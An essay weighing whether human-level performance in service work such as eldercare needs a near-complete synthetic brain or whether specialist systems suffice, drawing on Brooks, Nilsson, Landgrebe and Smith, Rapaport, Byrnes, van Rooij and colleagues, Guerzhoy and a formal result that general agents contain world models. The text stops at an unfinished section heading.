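# Does human-level general performance in service work require a near-complete synthetic brain?

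## What the claim says and how it can be read

Service work is paid work done for or with people, rather than making goods. It includes care, hospitality, retail, transport, cleaning, repair, customer support, and clerical and professional services. Machines have long done some of this work, such as washing dishes and dispensing cash, and programs now answer many customers' questions. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what kind of machine could do the whole range as well as people do. Some think it would have to be a near-complete synthetic brain, an artificial system that reproduces nearly all of what the human brain has or does. The robotics company Sanctuary AI and the writers Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith hold versions of this view. Others think specialist systems, each built for one task or a small family of tasks, will be enough, alone or in combination, and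 will cost less. Eric Drexler's picture of AI as a collection of services fits this second view.

Human-level general performance means doing varied jobs, including unfamiliar ones, about as well as a skilled person who has learned them. The phrase combines two measures, generality and capability. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) criticizes the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine with human breadth of ability. One definition it lists describes generality as the range of tasks an agent can solve and capability as the level of difficulty it can reach. A chess computer has great capability but almost no generality, while a care worker needs a fair amount of both.

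### One job, taken apart

In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* (2018), the roboticist Rodney Brooks described one service job in enough detail to show what the range involves. He proposed a robot eldercare worker as an improvement on the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges mistake its conversation for a person's. The robot would spend ten or twenty years in an ageing man's house, helping him to go on living there.

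At first the work is mostly housekeeping. The robot picks things up from the floor, treating a used tissue differently from a sock, and fetches things from high shelves. Later it also cooks and judges what Rodney should eat to stay healthy. It has to know whether the person at the door is a relative, a friend, a delivery driver or somebody who should not come in. Brooks expects the robot to use Rodney's medical records in daily decisions, and to be able to tell a visiting daughter that a bad reaction to a regular medicine may explain her father's mood, but he does not describe it giving out pills. Over the years Rodney begins to forget nouns, and the robot must work out what he means by "the red thing over there". Eventually it must lift him, helping him out of bed and on and off the toilet when he is frail and unsteady and may not be thinking clearly.

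These tasks overlap. Talking to Rodney makes it easier to lift him, and a human carer would notice during the lift that his pyjamas were wet, though this is unlikely to be on anyone's list of duties. If Rodney then asks the robot not to tell his children or his doctor, the robot has to weigh his privacy against his health, within a minute of starting the lift. The job is varied as much because its tasks overlap as because there are many of them, and the overlap also makes the job hard to divide among separate machines.

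Brooks added a desk job, which was to plan a hospital's dialysis ward, from the staffing to the boredom of people in the waiting room. He stipulated that no such ward had ever existed, so that the planner could not learn from earlier examples. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that people seldom design anything so new well on the first attempt. The objection is fair, and it is a reason to judge a machine against skilled people doing unfamiliar work, who also make early mistakes. Brooks wrote before the current generation of AI systems, so his account of what the jobs involve has held up better than his account of what machines cannot do.

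### Four readings of "near-complete synthetic brain"

On the *copy reading*, a machine that did all this would have to reproduce the brain's structure and activity. A whole brain emulation would meet this requirement. It is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. If an emulation of an experienced carer's brain controlled a suitable robot body, it would look after Rodney much as the carer would.

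On the looser *architecture reading*, the machine must follow the brain's principles of organisation but need not copy its detail. In a sceptical essay, Peter Kassan recounts newspaper reports from March 2005 that Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, was behind a new company that would apply neuroscience to reach human-level AI. A machine of the kind Hawkins had in mind would satisfy this reading.

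Many ordinary AI systems are also partly inspired by the brain. A neural network is a program in which many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, pass numbers to one another through connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Training means repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve the outputs. Inference means using the trained network to turn new inputs into outputs. A language model is a neural network trained largely to predict the next piece of a text, which can then answer questions, converse and write.

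Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, classed neural networks as attempts to imitate the brain, alongside models of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer (*Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, 2008). His example was a 1987 network that learned to pronounce written English. If so loose a resemblance were enough, the architecture reading would require little more than using a neural network, and hardly anyone would call a pronunciation program a synthetic brain. The reading is worth arguing about only if it requires the machine's overall design to follow the brain's.

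On the *faculties reading*, the machine needs a working equivalent of nearly every human mental faculty, however its builders achieve it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists ten faculties that could serve as a checklist, including perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, social cognition, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and holding back an impulse. A robot that combined a language model with cameras, a lasting memory and a planning program would satisfy the reading if together they supplied nearly everything on the list, even if none of them worked as the brain does. Brooks's own position is close to this one. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now* (2018), he set researchers four goals that the eldercare worker depends on: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language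 understanding of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He did not mind whether engineers copied how humans do these things, and he left open whether the robot would have to be conscious.

On the *scale reading*, the machine must use about as much computation as a brain, whatever its design. The usual measure is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second. A very large neural network would qualify if it ran at the brain's rate. That rate is an estimate, since nerve cells do not do decimal arithmetic. The comparison has to be with inference, the computation that a network uses while it works. Training takes a separate and often enormous amount of computation, whereas a person keeps learning on the job.

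A whole brain emulation would satisfy the first three readings and very probably the fourth, but none of the other readings implies copying a brain. Showing that a carer's job requires memory, planning and a sense of what other people know therefore supports the faculties reading, but gives no reason to think that neurons must be simulated. Arguments about synthetic brains often treat support for the first conclusion as support for the second.

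### Two senses of "general"

"General" is ambiguous too. It can mean that one system is able to take up any job. It can also mean that for every task there is some system that does it. Call the first *single-system generality* and the second *collective generality*. In logical notation, with D(s, t) for "system s does task t", they differ only in the order of two symbols:

- single-system generality: ∃s ∀t D(s, t), "there is a system that does every task";
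- collective generality: ∀t ∃s D(s, t), "for every task there is a system that does it".

The first implies the second, since the same system can do each task, but the second does not imply the first. Suppose Rodney needed only clean dishes, a lift out of bed and a reminder to take his tablets. A dishwasher, a powered hoist and an alarm clock would cover all three tasks, but each could do only one.

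Definitions of AGI do not always specify which sense applies. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the economic definitions as allowing "a system, or collection of systems" to do most paid work, so a large enough set of specialized systems could meet them. The paper also points out that a machine can displace a worker through cost and scale without matching human cognition.

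An engineer might try to close the gap by combining all the specialists in one system, with a dispatcher that passes each task to the right one. This works for a fixed list of tasks, as long as the dispatcher chooses correctly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) calls such a machine a "Kludge AI", which is superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. The essay concedes that individual people have much the same profile. However, the Kludge AI can't apply what it has learned in one field to another. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) makes the same distinction, between a system that can do any task and one that can learn any task, and accepts that a very large collection of narrow abilities can come close to the first.

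So the two senses differ over new tasks, and over moments such as the wet pyjamas, when the difficulty is noticing that there is a task. They also differ in what a defender of the claim about brains has to show. Under collective generality, the defender must find at least one task in service work that only a brain could do. Researchers informally call tasks "AI-complete" if they suspect that the tasks need general intelligence, but the list has changed over time. It used to include machine translation, which language models now do. Under single-system generality, the defender can accept that every task on its own has a simple mechanical solution and still argue that one worker able to move among them all would need a brain.

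### Nilsson's employment test

In a 2005 paper, which the Foresight Institute quotes at length, Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and the fraction of jobs that machines perform acceptably would measure the field's progress. He took a sample of 22 occupations from a public list of more than 1,500. Most of the 22 are service work, including home health aide, receptionist, dishwasher, small engine repairer, retail salesperson, tour guide, and marriage and family counsellor. He replied to colleagues who might find the test far too hard that humans do all of those things.

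He later softened one condition. Because many jobs will disappear for other reasons, the test should be whether machines could do a job, not whether employers have automated it. MIRI suggested testing this with a vocational exam for each job, like the written and road tests for a commercial driving licence, and admitted that hardly anyone could pass a long series of them. A fair human baseline, the measured performance of the people a machine is compared with, therefore comes from different skilled people for each job.

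As Nilsson worded it, a collection of specialist systems could pass, because the fraction of jobs that machines can do can rise one specialist at a time. Nilsson (2010), in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, repeats a similar image from the economist Robin Hanson, of machines as a sea that slowly floods the lower ground of human work. Nilsson himself preferred a single system. In the 2005 paper, he argued against automating jobs through special-purpose systems and for "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) reproduce the passage in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* and illustrate the appeal of such systems with Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Moving Watson's technology to call-centre support would have taken substantial reprogramming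 and human scoring of data, which they compare to performing brain surgery on a person before each new sort of task. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues for specialisation instead.

Nilsson's preference does not commit him to a synthetic brain. In his 2008 lecture, he listed imitating the brain as one of six approaches, alongside programming particular skills and educating simple, childlike programs, and said we would have to wait and see which would succeed. Earlier, in *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) had predicted general programs that use specialised ones as tools, as people do. That arrangement does not fit neatly into either camp, because it has one general program, which may or may not need to resemble a brain, and leaves much of the skilled work to specialised ones.

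### What could refute the claim

The claim is that no machine can do the work unless it is a near-complete synthetic brain, in one of the four senses. A single working counterexample refutes a claim of this form, and chess provided one. In 1958 Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote, in a passage MIRI quotes, that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. They added that there might be a trick to it, a device as unlike human thought as the wheel is unlike the leg. IBM's Deep Blue later beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but could not readily apply its skill to anything else.

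Deep Blue showed that a machine can match human performance without a near-complete synthetic brain, but only in chess. A collection of such machines, one for each task, would establish collective generality but would neither support nor weaken the claim about a single versatile worker. Brooks makes a similar point about aeroplanes, the favourite example of people who think that engineers can ignore biology. Aeroplanes fly faster and farther than birds without resembling them much, but they still cannot take a person from the ground to a perch in a tall tree.

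Failures are weaker evidence than successes here. If no robot can yet look after Rodney, the reason may be that only a brain could, or it may be poor hands, too little training data or too little money. Repeated failure by well-funded teams makes the necessity claim more probable, especially if the failures share a cause that doesn't affect brains, but it cannot prove a statement about every machine that anyone might build. Human success cannot prove it either, because it shows only that a brain is sufficient for the work. A proof would have to derive, from the work itself, what any agent that does it must contain. Those who think specialists are enough can prove their case by producing a system that does the work, but the lack of such a system so far does not disprove it.

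The two sides can still dispute whether a given machine counts as a counterexample. Since the claim is about performance, a machine can count even if it works differently from a person, so long as the customer gets as good a service. Ernest Davis, in a chapter for the OECD, observes that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of simply doing what people did. In MIRI's example, Google's early driverless cars relied on precise road maps made in advance. A stronger objection is that the machine depends on hidden human labour. Brooks recalls that when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, somebody remarked that Lee had the support of a cup of coffee and AlphaGo that of 200 engineers. Similarly, if a robot can care for Rodney only when a remote operator takes over the difficult lifts, the quality of his care reflects the combined performance of the robot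 and the operator.

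## Arguments that only something like a human brain would do

### From every job to a human-like mind

In Sanctuary AI's *The Case for General-Purpose Robots Over Special-Purpose Robots*, Geordie Rose, the company's co-founder and former chief executive, starts from the work and tries to infer what kind of machine could do it. His argument has four steps:

1. A general-purpose robot is one that can do any job in the economy, from nursing to driving a truck.
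2. These jobs take place in an unpredictable world, among tools and rooms that people designed for themselves.
3. The more kinds of task a machine has to do in that world, the more it must resemble people in body and mind.
4. A general-purpose robot therefore needs a human-like body and human-like intelligence.

Sanctuary AI develops such robots to sell, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The argument's weak point is its third step, which Rose supports better for bodies than for minds. He reports that 98.6% of all work requires hand dexterity too precise for conventional robots. For minds, he says a versatile robot would need to sense its surroundings, have memories, act on the world and understand it as people do.

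If "human-like intelligence" means the ability to do what people do, the conclusion adds little to the definition of the robot in the first step. The conclusion doesn't follow if the phrase means a mind that works as a human mind does, because a robot could remember where Rodney keeps his tablets by looking up the location in a database, which serves as a memory without resembling the brain's. Rose's list therefore doesn't support the copy reading, and it supports the faculties reading only for a single machine that has to do every job.

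Rose's main historical evidence is the computer. Some early computers did only one thing, such as calculating bomb trajectories. General-purpose processors were worse at any particular calculation, but they won because buyers wanted one machine for both spreadsheets and games. This is a good commercial argument for generality, but it fits poorly with the third step, because processors became general without resembling the people whose work they do. Rose also points out that processors work in a stable, engineered environment and robots do not, and he concedes that a special-purpose machine will always be better at any specific problem. He says that prototypes from Sanctuary and others already do real tasks, but with a human "pilot" controlling the robot. The pilot supplies the intelligence, and Sanctuary's software is meant to learn from the demonstrations.

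In *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), the lawyer Subhomoy Bakshi makes a more careful argument of the same kind. He defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any field, given enough time and information, and looks for properties that any system with this capacity must have, whatever it is made of. He keeps a property only if a system without it would fall short of the definition in some substantial class of fields, and only if at least two independent research traditions support it. Twenty-three of his thirty candidates remain. One of these is symbol grounding, a connection between a system's internal symbols and the things they stand for. A robot without it might use the word "pyjamas" fluently but be unable to connect the word with the wet cloth in front of it.

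Symbol grounding is not a property of neurons, so this argument also supports at most the faculties reading. Its difficulty is that human intelligence is the only available example of general intelligence, as Bakshi acknowledges. His necessity test is meant to separate what any general intelligence needs from what humans happen to have, but applying it to one example takes a good deal of judgement. He examines six of the properties in depth and describes the other seventeen as candidates that need more investigation. Other researchers have tried to replace such judgement with proof, for instance by deriving that a sufficiently general agent must contain a world model.

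### From a complex brain to an impossible machine

Landgrebe and Smith start from the brain instead. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs the argument of their book's first edition. William Rapaport is an AI researcher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also teaches. In a shortened form, the argument runs:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software.
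2. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
3. The human brain is a complex system.
4. It is mathematically impossible to model complex systems well enough to predict their behaviour.
5. Human-level machine intelligence is therefore impossible.

The first premise is the copy reading, stated outright. Landgrebe and Smith use the rest of the argument to argue that this requirement cannot be met, so their case does not support a company that hopes to build a synthetic brain. It could accept the first premise but would have to reject the fourth. Someone who thinks that specialists are enough can reject the first premise and ignore the others.

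A complex system, in the technical sense used here, constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, its parts affect one another, and the range of states open to it keeps changing. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate the argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world* and rely most on one property of such systems, non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble devised by Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Across many players, the average growth factor per round is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, a gain of 5%. For one player over many rounds, it is √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949, a loss of about 5%. A player who starts with £100, wins once and loses once, in either order, has £90 left.

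This matters for machine learning because training only reduces a network's errors on a sample of past cases. Good results on that sample reliably predict future results if the future cases come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case occur with the same frequencies. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the distribution keeps shifting and past success doesn't guarantee future success. A robot trained on thousands of mornings in other people's houses could still encounter a morning in Rodney's house unlike any of them.

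The robot may still succeed without a guarantee. Some non-ergodic processes can be modelled, since two lines of arithmetic describe Peters's gamble completely. Landgrebe and Smith say that this simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. They also hold that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, an ability they call intelligence. But they are materialists, so on their own view a physical system already copes with an unpredictable world. Unpredictability alone therefore does not mean that a machine must fail. They must also show that nobody can build anything else that copes as the brain does.

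Rapaport disputes the first premise of that claim. In his terms, one system simulates another's behaviour if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, and emulates it if it also uses the same method, perhaps down to how it stores data. He thinks most AI researchers are trying to simulate human abilities. He adds that there is no standard human brain to emulate, and that a machine would only have to perform somewhere within the range of human ability. He also objects that Landgrebe and Smith treat the brain, the neurocognitive system and intelligence as the same thing, when the dispute is about whether intelligence needs a brain.

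Rapaport also thinks they set the standard too high. In their book, they call inexact predictions insufficient for a machine that replaces people in complex tasks, and they want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers are not that reliable, and Rapaport would instead compare the total number of serious accidents. People act on incomplete models of the world because a complete one would overwhelm them. Comparing machines with people also suits care work, where a good human carer sometimes misjudges a mood or forgets an appointment.

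Rapaport's objection to the fourth premise concerns the meaning of "impossible". The word could mean that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems, or that no method could ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the second, and compare their claim to the halting problem. No program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop, because assuming that such a program exists leads to a contradiction. But Landgrebe and Smith derive no such contradiction. They argue that existing mathematics is inadequate, that the missing advance would have to be greater than the invention of calculus, and that eminent physicists such as Richard Feynman thought it would never come. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. He compares the whole argument to saying that only a ladder could reach the moon and that no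 ladder is long enough.

The second edition of Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) keeps the same core argument. The 2026 essay draws on that edition and takes up several of Rapaport's points without mentioning him. Landgrebe and Smith accept that useful partial models of complex systems exist, including language models, and that a computer could simulate a brain if somebody had the right equations and starting conditions. But they claim that nobody can get these, because a full physical simulation would need the initial state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the environment with which the brain exchanges energy and information.

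This is a strong reason to doubt that anyone will copy a brain particle by particle, and no one has yet emulated a human brain even at a coarser level. But it concerns what people can find out in practice, so it does not establish the mathematical impossibility that Rapaport found missing.

The essay argues that a partial model of the brain would not be enough because intelligence requires the whole system. Its evidence is that intoxication and neurological illness impair thought even when they disrupt only part of the brain. These cases show that a human brain depends on its own parts, but not that a machine with a different design needs a counterpart for each one. The economist Robin Hanson draws the opposite conclusion from similar evidence, because people on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with the signals between neurons can still do most of what most jobs require.

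Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single course of events and could not forecast an open environment. This limitation would matter to a scientist who wanted a predictive theory, but not much to Rodney, because his human carer also lives through a single course of events and cannot forecast it.

The essay also disputes the test results that others cite as evidence of general ability. It cites OpenAI's audit of 138 programming problems from a popular test, which found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that a faulty test cannot show that an ability is absent. They predict that machines will fail tests made of constantly renewed material the machines have never seen. This prediction can be checked by experiment, unlike their appeal to mathematics.

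### The same function in a different machine

Rapaport's distinction between simulating and emulating belongs to functionalism, a broader position in the philosophy of mind, which holds that what makes something a memory or a belief is the job it does, not the material that does it. If so, one mental function can have many physical forms, which philosophers call multiple realisability. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with sorting. One can sort items by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, or by taking the items one at a time and inserting each in its proper place. Both methods give the same result, and a brain, a computer, a system of water pipes or a group of people could carry out either.

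Hanson gives the example of an artificial ear, which reproduces the signals that matter for hearing without simulating all the physical processes in a living ear. Someone with one artificial ear and one natural ear could probably tell the difference, but the device serves most of the same practical purposes. However, an ear has a fairly narrow function, and the analogy leaves open whether engineers could do the same for a whole brain.

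The AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that people could write programs that reproduce at least the abilities that make up human intelligence, without copying the brain's mechanisms. He accepts that parts of the brain may work in ways too intricate for anyone ever to understand, because evolution can retain any physical quirk that happens to help. One of his examples is a small cluster of nerve cells in crustaceans, which uses an extraordinarily complicated mechanism to produce a regular oscillation that a programmer can produce in one line of code. Byrnes thinks that this holds widely. He argues that a useful circuit must depend on some regularity in the animal's surroundings, and that people can identify what the circuit achieves and write a program that achieves the same.

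Byrnes concludes from this that working out the main principles of human intelligence should be easier than fully understanding the nervous system of a microscopic worm. Human intelligence is a known set of abilities, such as holding a conversation and inventing tools, so researchers know what they have to explain. The worm's nervous system evolved for survival in every situation that worms meet, and nobody has a list of those situations. A chemical that one of its neurons releases might be a signal or waste. Byrnes is comparing different tasks, and he agrees that a human brain is far harder to understand than a worm's if the task is the same for both.

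Byrnes uses "brain-inspired AI" to mean a system that copies or reinvents the brain's high-level algorithms without imitating its cells. He expects it to arrive before anyone can transfer a particular mind to a computer. His view makes the architecture reading a promising guide for engineers and counts against the copy reading, but it does not show that a machine has to follow the brain's design. He admits that his optimism rests partly on intuition and that many neuroscientists expect the study of the brain to take centuries.

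Byrnes is most confident about the neocortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning system. He is less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he locates inborn responses. An instinct may have helped our ancestors in hundreds of situations and harmed them in nearly as many, in which case there may be no simple description of what it computes. Byrnes doubts that a machine needs human social instincts to be generally intelligent, but a care worker might need some of what they provide, such as an immediate sense that a silence means embarrassment. If so, his argument is weakest for the jobs that involve the most contact with people, though even there a machine could perhaps learn the useful responses without having the instincts.

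### Whether a machine can learn the function from examples

A programmer can write down what a rhythm generator has to do. Nobody can write down everything that a good carer does, so engineers usually train a network on examples. A mathematical theorem guarantees that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. As Landgrebe and Smith point out, this shows that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that no practical method could find them for human behaviour. Their argument has three steps:

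1. To build human-like AI by machine learning is to find, from samples of human behaviour, a program that behaves approximately as people do.
2. Any fast method for doing this would also give a fast solution to a problem already known to be intractable.
3. No fast method for building human-like AI by machine learning therefore exists.

A problem is tractable, in this sense, if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps for an input of size n takes about a thousand steps when n is 10 and about 10³⁰ when n is 100.

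The paper imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation s with something that a person might do in it, both written as strings of zeros and ones. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of human-like behaviours in situation s. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than a limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

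The left side is the probability that the program's behaviour is human-like in a random situation. The fraction on the right is the score from guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin. If two out of ten possible behaviours were human-like in every situation, guessing would score 20%, and the program would only have to do slightly better. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n, and Ingenia need not succeed every time. Her data contain no errors, she may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. Even so, the paper's "Ingenia Theorem" states that her task is NP-hard, which makes it intractable on the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

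The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings labelled 0 or 1 and promises that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it many times on the labelled strings, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, then test each resulting program on new samples and keep the best. If the best program clearly beat guessing, the first alternative would be true, and otherwise the second. She would have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

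Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems produced in the next few decades will be "decoys", which seem human-like only until somebody tests them rigorously. They add that building the mind in pieces would not help, because a fast way to make the pieces and fit them together would be a fast way to make the whole. So if the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would count against both assembling a human-like mind from specialists and training one large network. It would not rule out separate specialists, such as a chess program.

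Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that D changes meaning between the problem statement, where it is the distribution of human behaviour, and the proof, where it is any distribution that a fast program can sample from. A method that learned human behaviour might fail on the artificial strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, and then there would be no contradiction. For example, the labels might come from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can work backwards from the output. People's responses to situations are highly structured (a person who plays chess nearly always makes legal moves), and nobody has shown that they resemble the output of such a function.

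To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labelling of images in ImageNet, a large collection of pictures. Its steps stay the same, so it would show that no machine can practically learn to classify these images. But neural networks had learned to do so by 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

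Van Rooij and colleagues say that Ingenia's favourable conditions make her task easier than the real one, so real engineers face at least as much difficulty. Guerzhoy points out that they have not proved this. Their proof requires Ingenia's method to work on arbitrary distributions, and they have not ruled out that this is harder than learning from human data.

A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. It would also have to account for the built-in tendencies of learning methods to find some patterns more easily than others. The design of convolutional networks, for instance, suits natural images. A defender of the theorem might reply that people can follow any algorithm, including one whose outputs no machine could learn to predict. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, because human working memory is limited. If they use pen and paper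 and the data include their notes, learning may become easier. If the data leave out a secret key that a person used to encrypt a message, the message would certainly be impossible to predict, but we can infer little about ordinary behaviour from this case.

Guerzhoy's objection defeats the claimed proof that human-level AI is intractable. He does not claim to have proved that it is tractable, so it remains open whether human behaviour as a whole can be learned in practice.

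Even a repaired theorem would support none of the four readings. It would show a limit on what engineers can learn from samples of behaviour, and the same limit would apply to a network organised like a brain if they trained it on those samples. An emulation made by measuring a brain would avoid the theorem, because nobody would be learning it from behaviour, but that does not show that emulation is necessary. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that many algorithms other than our own could behave in a sufficiently human-like way. The theorem also concerns behaving as people do, which a service does not always require. For example, a powered hoist gets Rodney out of bed in a way that no human carer would.

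## What a general agent must contain, according to formal results

Bakshi relied on judgement, but one can also assume that an agent does a wide range of things well and try to prove what it must contain. The main candidate is a world model, which is information inside the agent for predicting what will follow from each action in each situation. Researchers use the term loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) lists meanings ranging from learned simulators to video generators, and notes that even a rule for choosing actions can contain a world model implicitly.

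In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), Brooks, who also proposed the robot eldercare worker, argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot could behave intelligently by repeatedly sensing and acting, without learning an explicit representation of its surroundings. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that agents without explicit world models now handle a wide range of tasks, but ask whether these agents have learned a world model implicitly.

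The good regulator theorem, an older result, does not settle the matter against Brooks, though it seemed to. Conant and Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but Richens and colleagues explain that the theorem proves much less. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way and not at random. Conant and Ashby interpret this fixed response as the model. But the response can be the same for every state, as with a heater that is always on and contains no information about the house.

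### A robot, a faulty machine and an engineer

Richens and colleagues describe an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They assume that there are finitely many states, that the agent always sees which state it is in, that the transition probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other through some series of actions. The last assumption excludes irreversible events, such as Rodney's broken hip.

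A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as getting to the kitchen and then starting the dishwasher. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also include alternatives, any one of which is enough to achieve it. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot dealing with a faulty machine can either repair it, through a fixed series of actions that must each have the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault.

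Suppose the repair has ten steps, each of which works with probability 0.9, and the robot has an even chance of finding an engineer. The repair would succeed with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so the best possible robot looks for the engineer and succeeds half the time. The theorem requires only that, for every goal of depth up to n, the robot's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is a failure rate relative to the best. With δ = 0.1, the robot must succeed at least 45% of the time, so it can't choose the repair. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the robot's internal workings or training.

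### How choices reveal a world model

The repair is the better choice only if each of the ten steps works with a probability above about 0.933, because 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5. If a perfect robot goes to look for the engineer instead, an observer can infer that the probability is no higher than that, without watching any repairs. The proof uses many either-or questions like this one, arranged so that the answers narrow down the value of one transition probability, p.

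Let p be the chance that a valve holds when the robot tightens it. A questioner chooses a number of attempts, m, and a threshold, k, and gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- press the left button, then tighten the valve m times and have it hold at most k times;
- press the right button, then tighten the valve m times and have it hold more than k times.

The robot's first action commits it to one alternative. After that it cannot improve its odds, because each attempt works with probability p and the robot can always return to a loose valve eventually. It should therefore press the button for the more probable alternative. With p = 0.9 and 25 attempts, the chances are as follows.

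| Threshold k | At most k successes (left) | More than k successes (right) | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.236 | 0.764 | right |
| 22 | 0.463 | 0.537 | right |
| 23 | 0.729 | 0.271 | left |
| 24 | 0.928 | 0.072 | left |

The robot switches to the left button at k = 23. Subtracting a half from 23 and dividing by the 25 attempts gives 0.9, the true probability. A robot with δ = 0.1 must switch at the same point, because pressing the left button at k = 22 would give it only 86% of the best available chance. Repeating the questions for every state, action and outcome produces a complete table of transition probabilities.

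The estimate is not always so exact. The number of successes has a mean of mp and a standard deviation of √(mp(1−p)), and an agent with failure rate δ must switch within 1/√(1−δ) standard deviations of the mean. Dividing by m turns this into a limit on the error in p. Each attempt takes two sub-goals (tightening the valve and getting the required result) and the button takes one, so the depth is n = 2m + 1. If p̂ is the estimate, Theorem 1 of the paper states that

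|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

For p = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.45 for n = 2, 0.20 for n = 6 and 0.06 for n = 51 (the depth of the 25-attempt question). At n = 2 the limit is nearly useless, since the estimate could be anything from 0.45 to 1. Greater depth can make up for poor performance. A robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9) would need n = 451 to reach the same limit of 0.06. So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate world model if its failure rate stays below some fixed level over very long tasks.

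The bound is weaker for rare events. If an event has probability 0.01, the limit on the error for δ = 0.1 and n = 51 is 0.021, about twice the probability. Richens and colleagues point out that a competent agent need not model such an event at all. This is a serious gap in care work, where a fall during a lift is rare but matters more than most everyday events.

### What "contain" means

Theorem 1 shows that somebody could calculate the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. The agent need not store them in a recognisable form or use them to plan. An enormous table listing the right button for every question would satisfy the theorem, because the table would carry the same information.

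Brooks's view is therefore still partly tenable, since engineers may not have to build an explicit model into the machine. But the machine still needs the information such a model would contain. The maintenance robot can sense the current state of the world, but the choice between the repair and the engineer depends on what would happen later, which no sensor can measure.

Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. Their theorem applies to natural agents as well as artificial ones, so if an accurate model of some environment is out of reach, people cannot be reliable at long, varied tasks there either. This limits the support the theorem gives to Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that nobody can model an open environment well enough. The theorem also assumes that transition probabilities never change, which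 Landgrebe and Smith deny, so it does not directly apply to the world as they describe it.

### A test with twenty states

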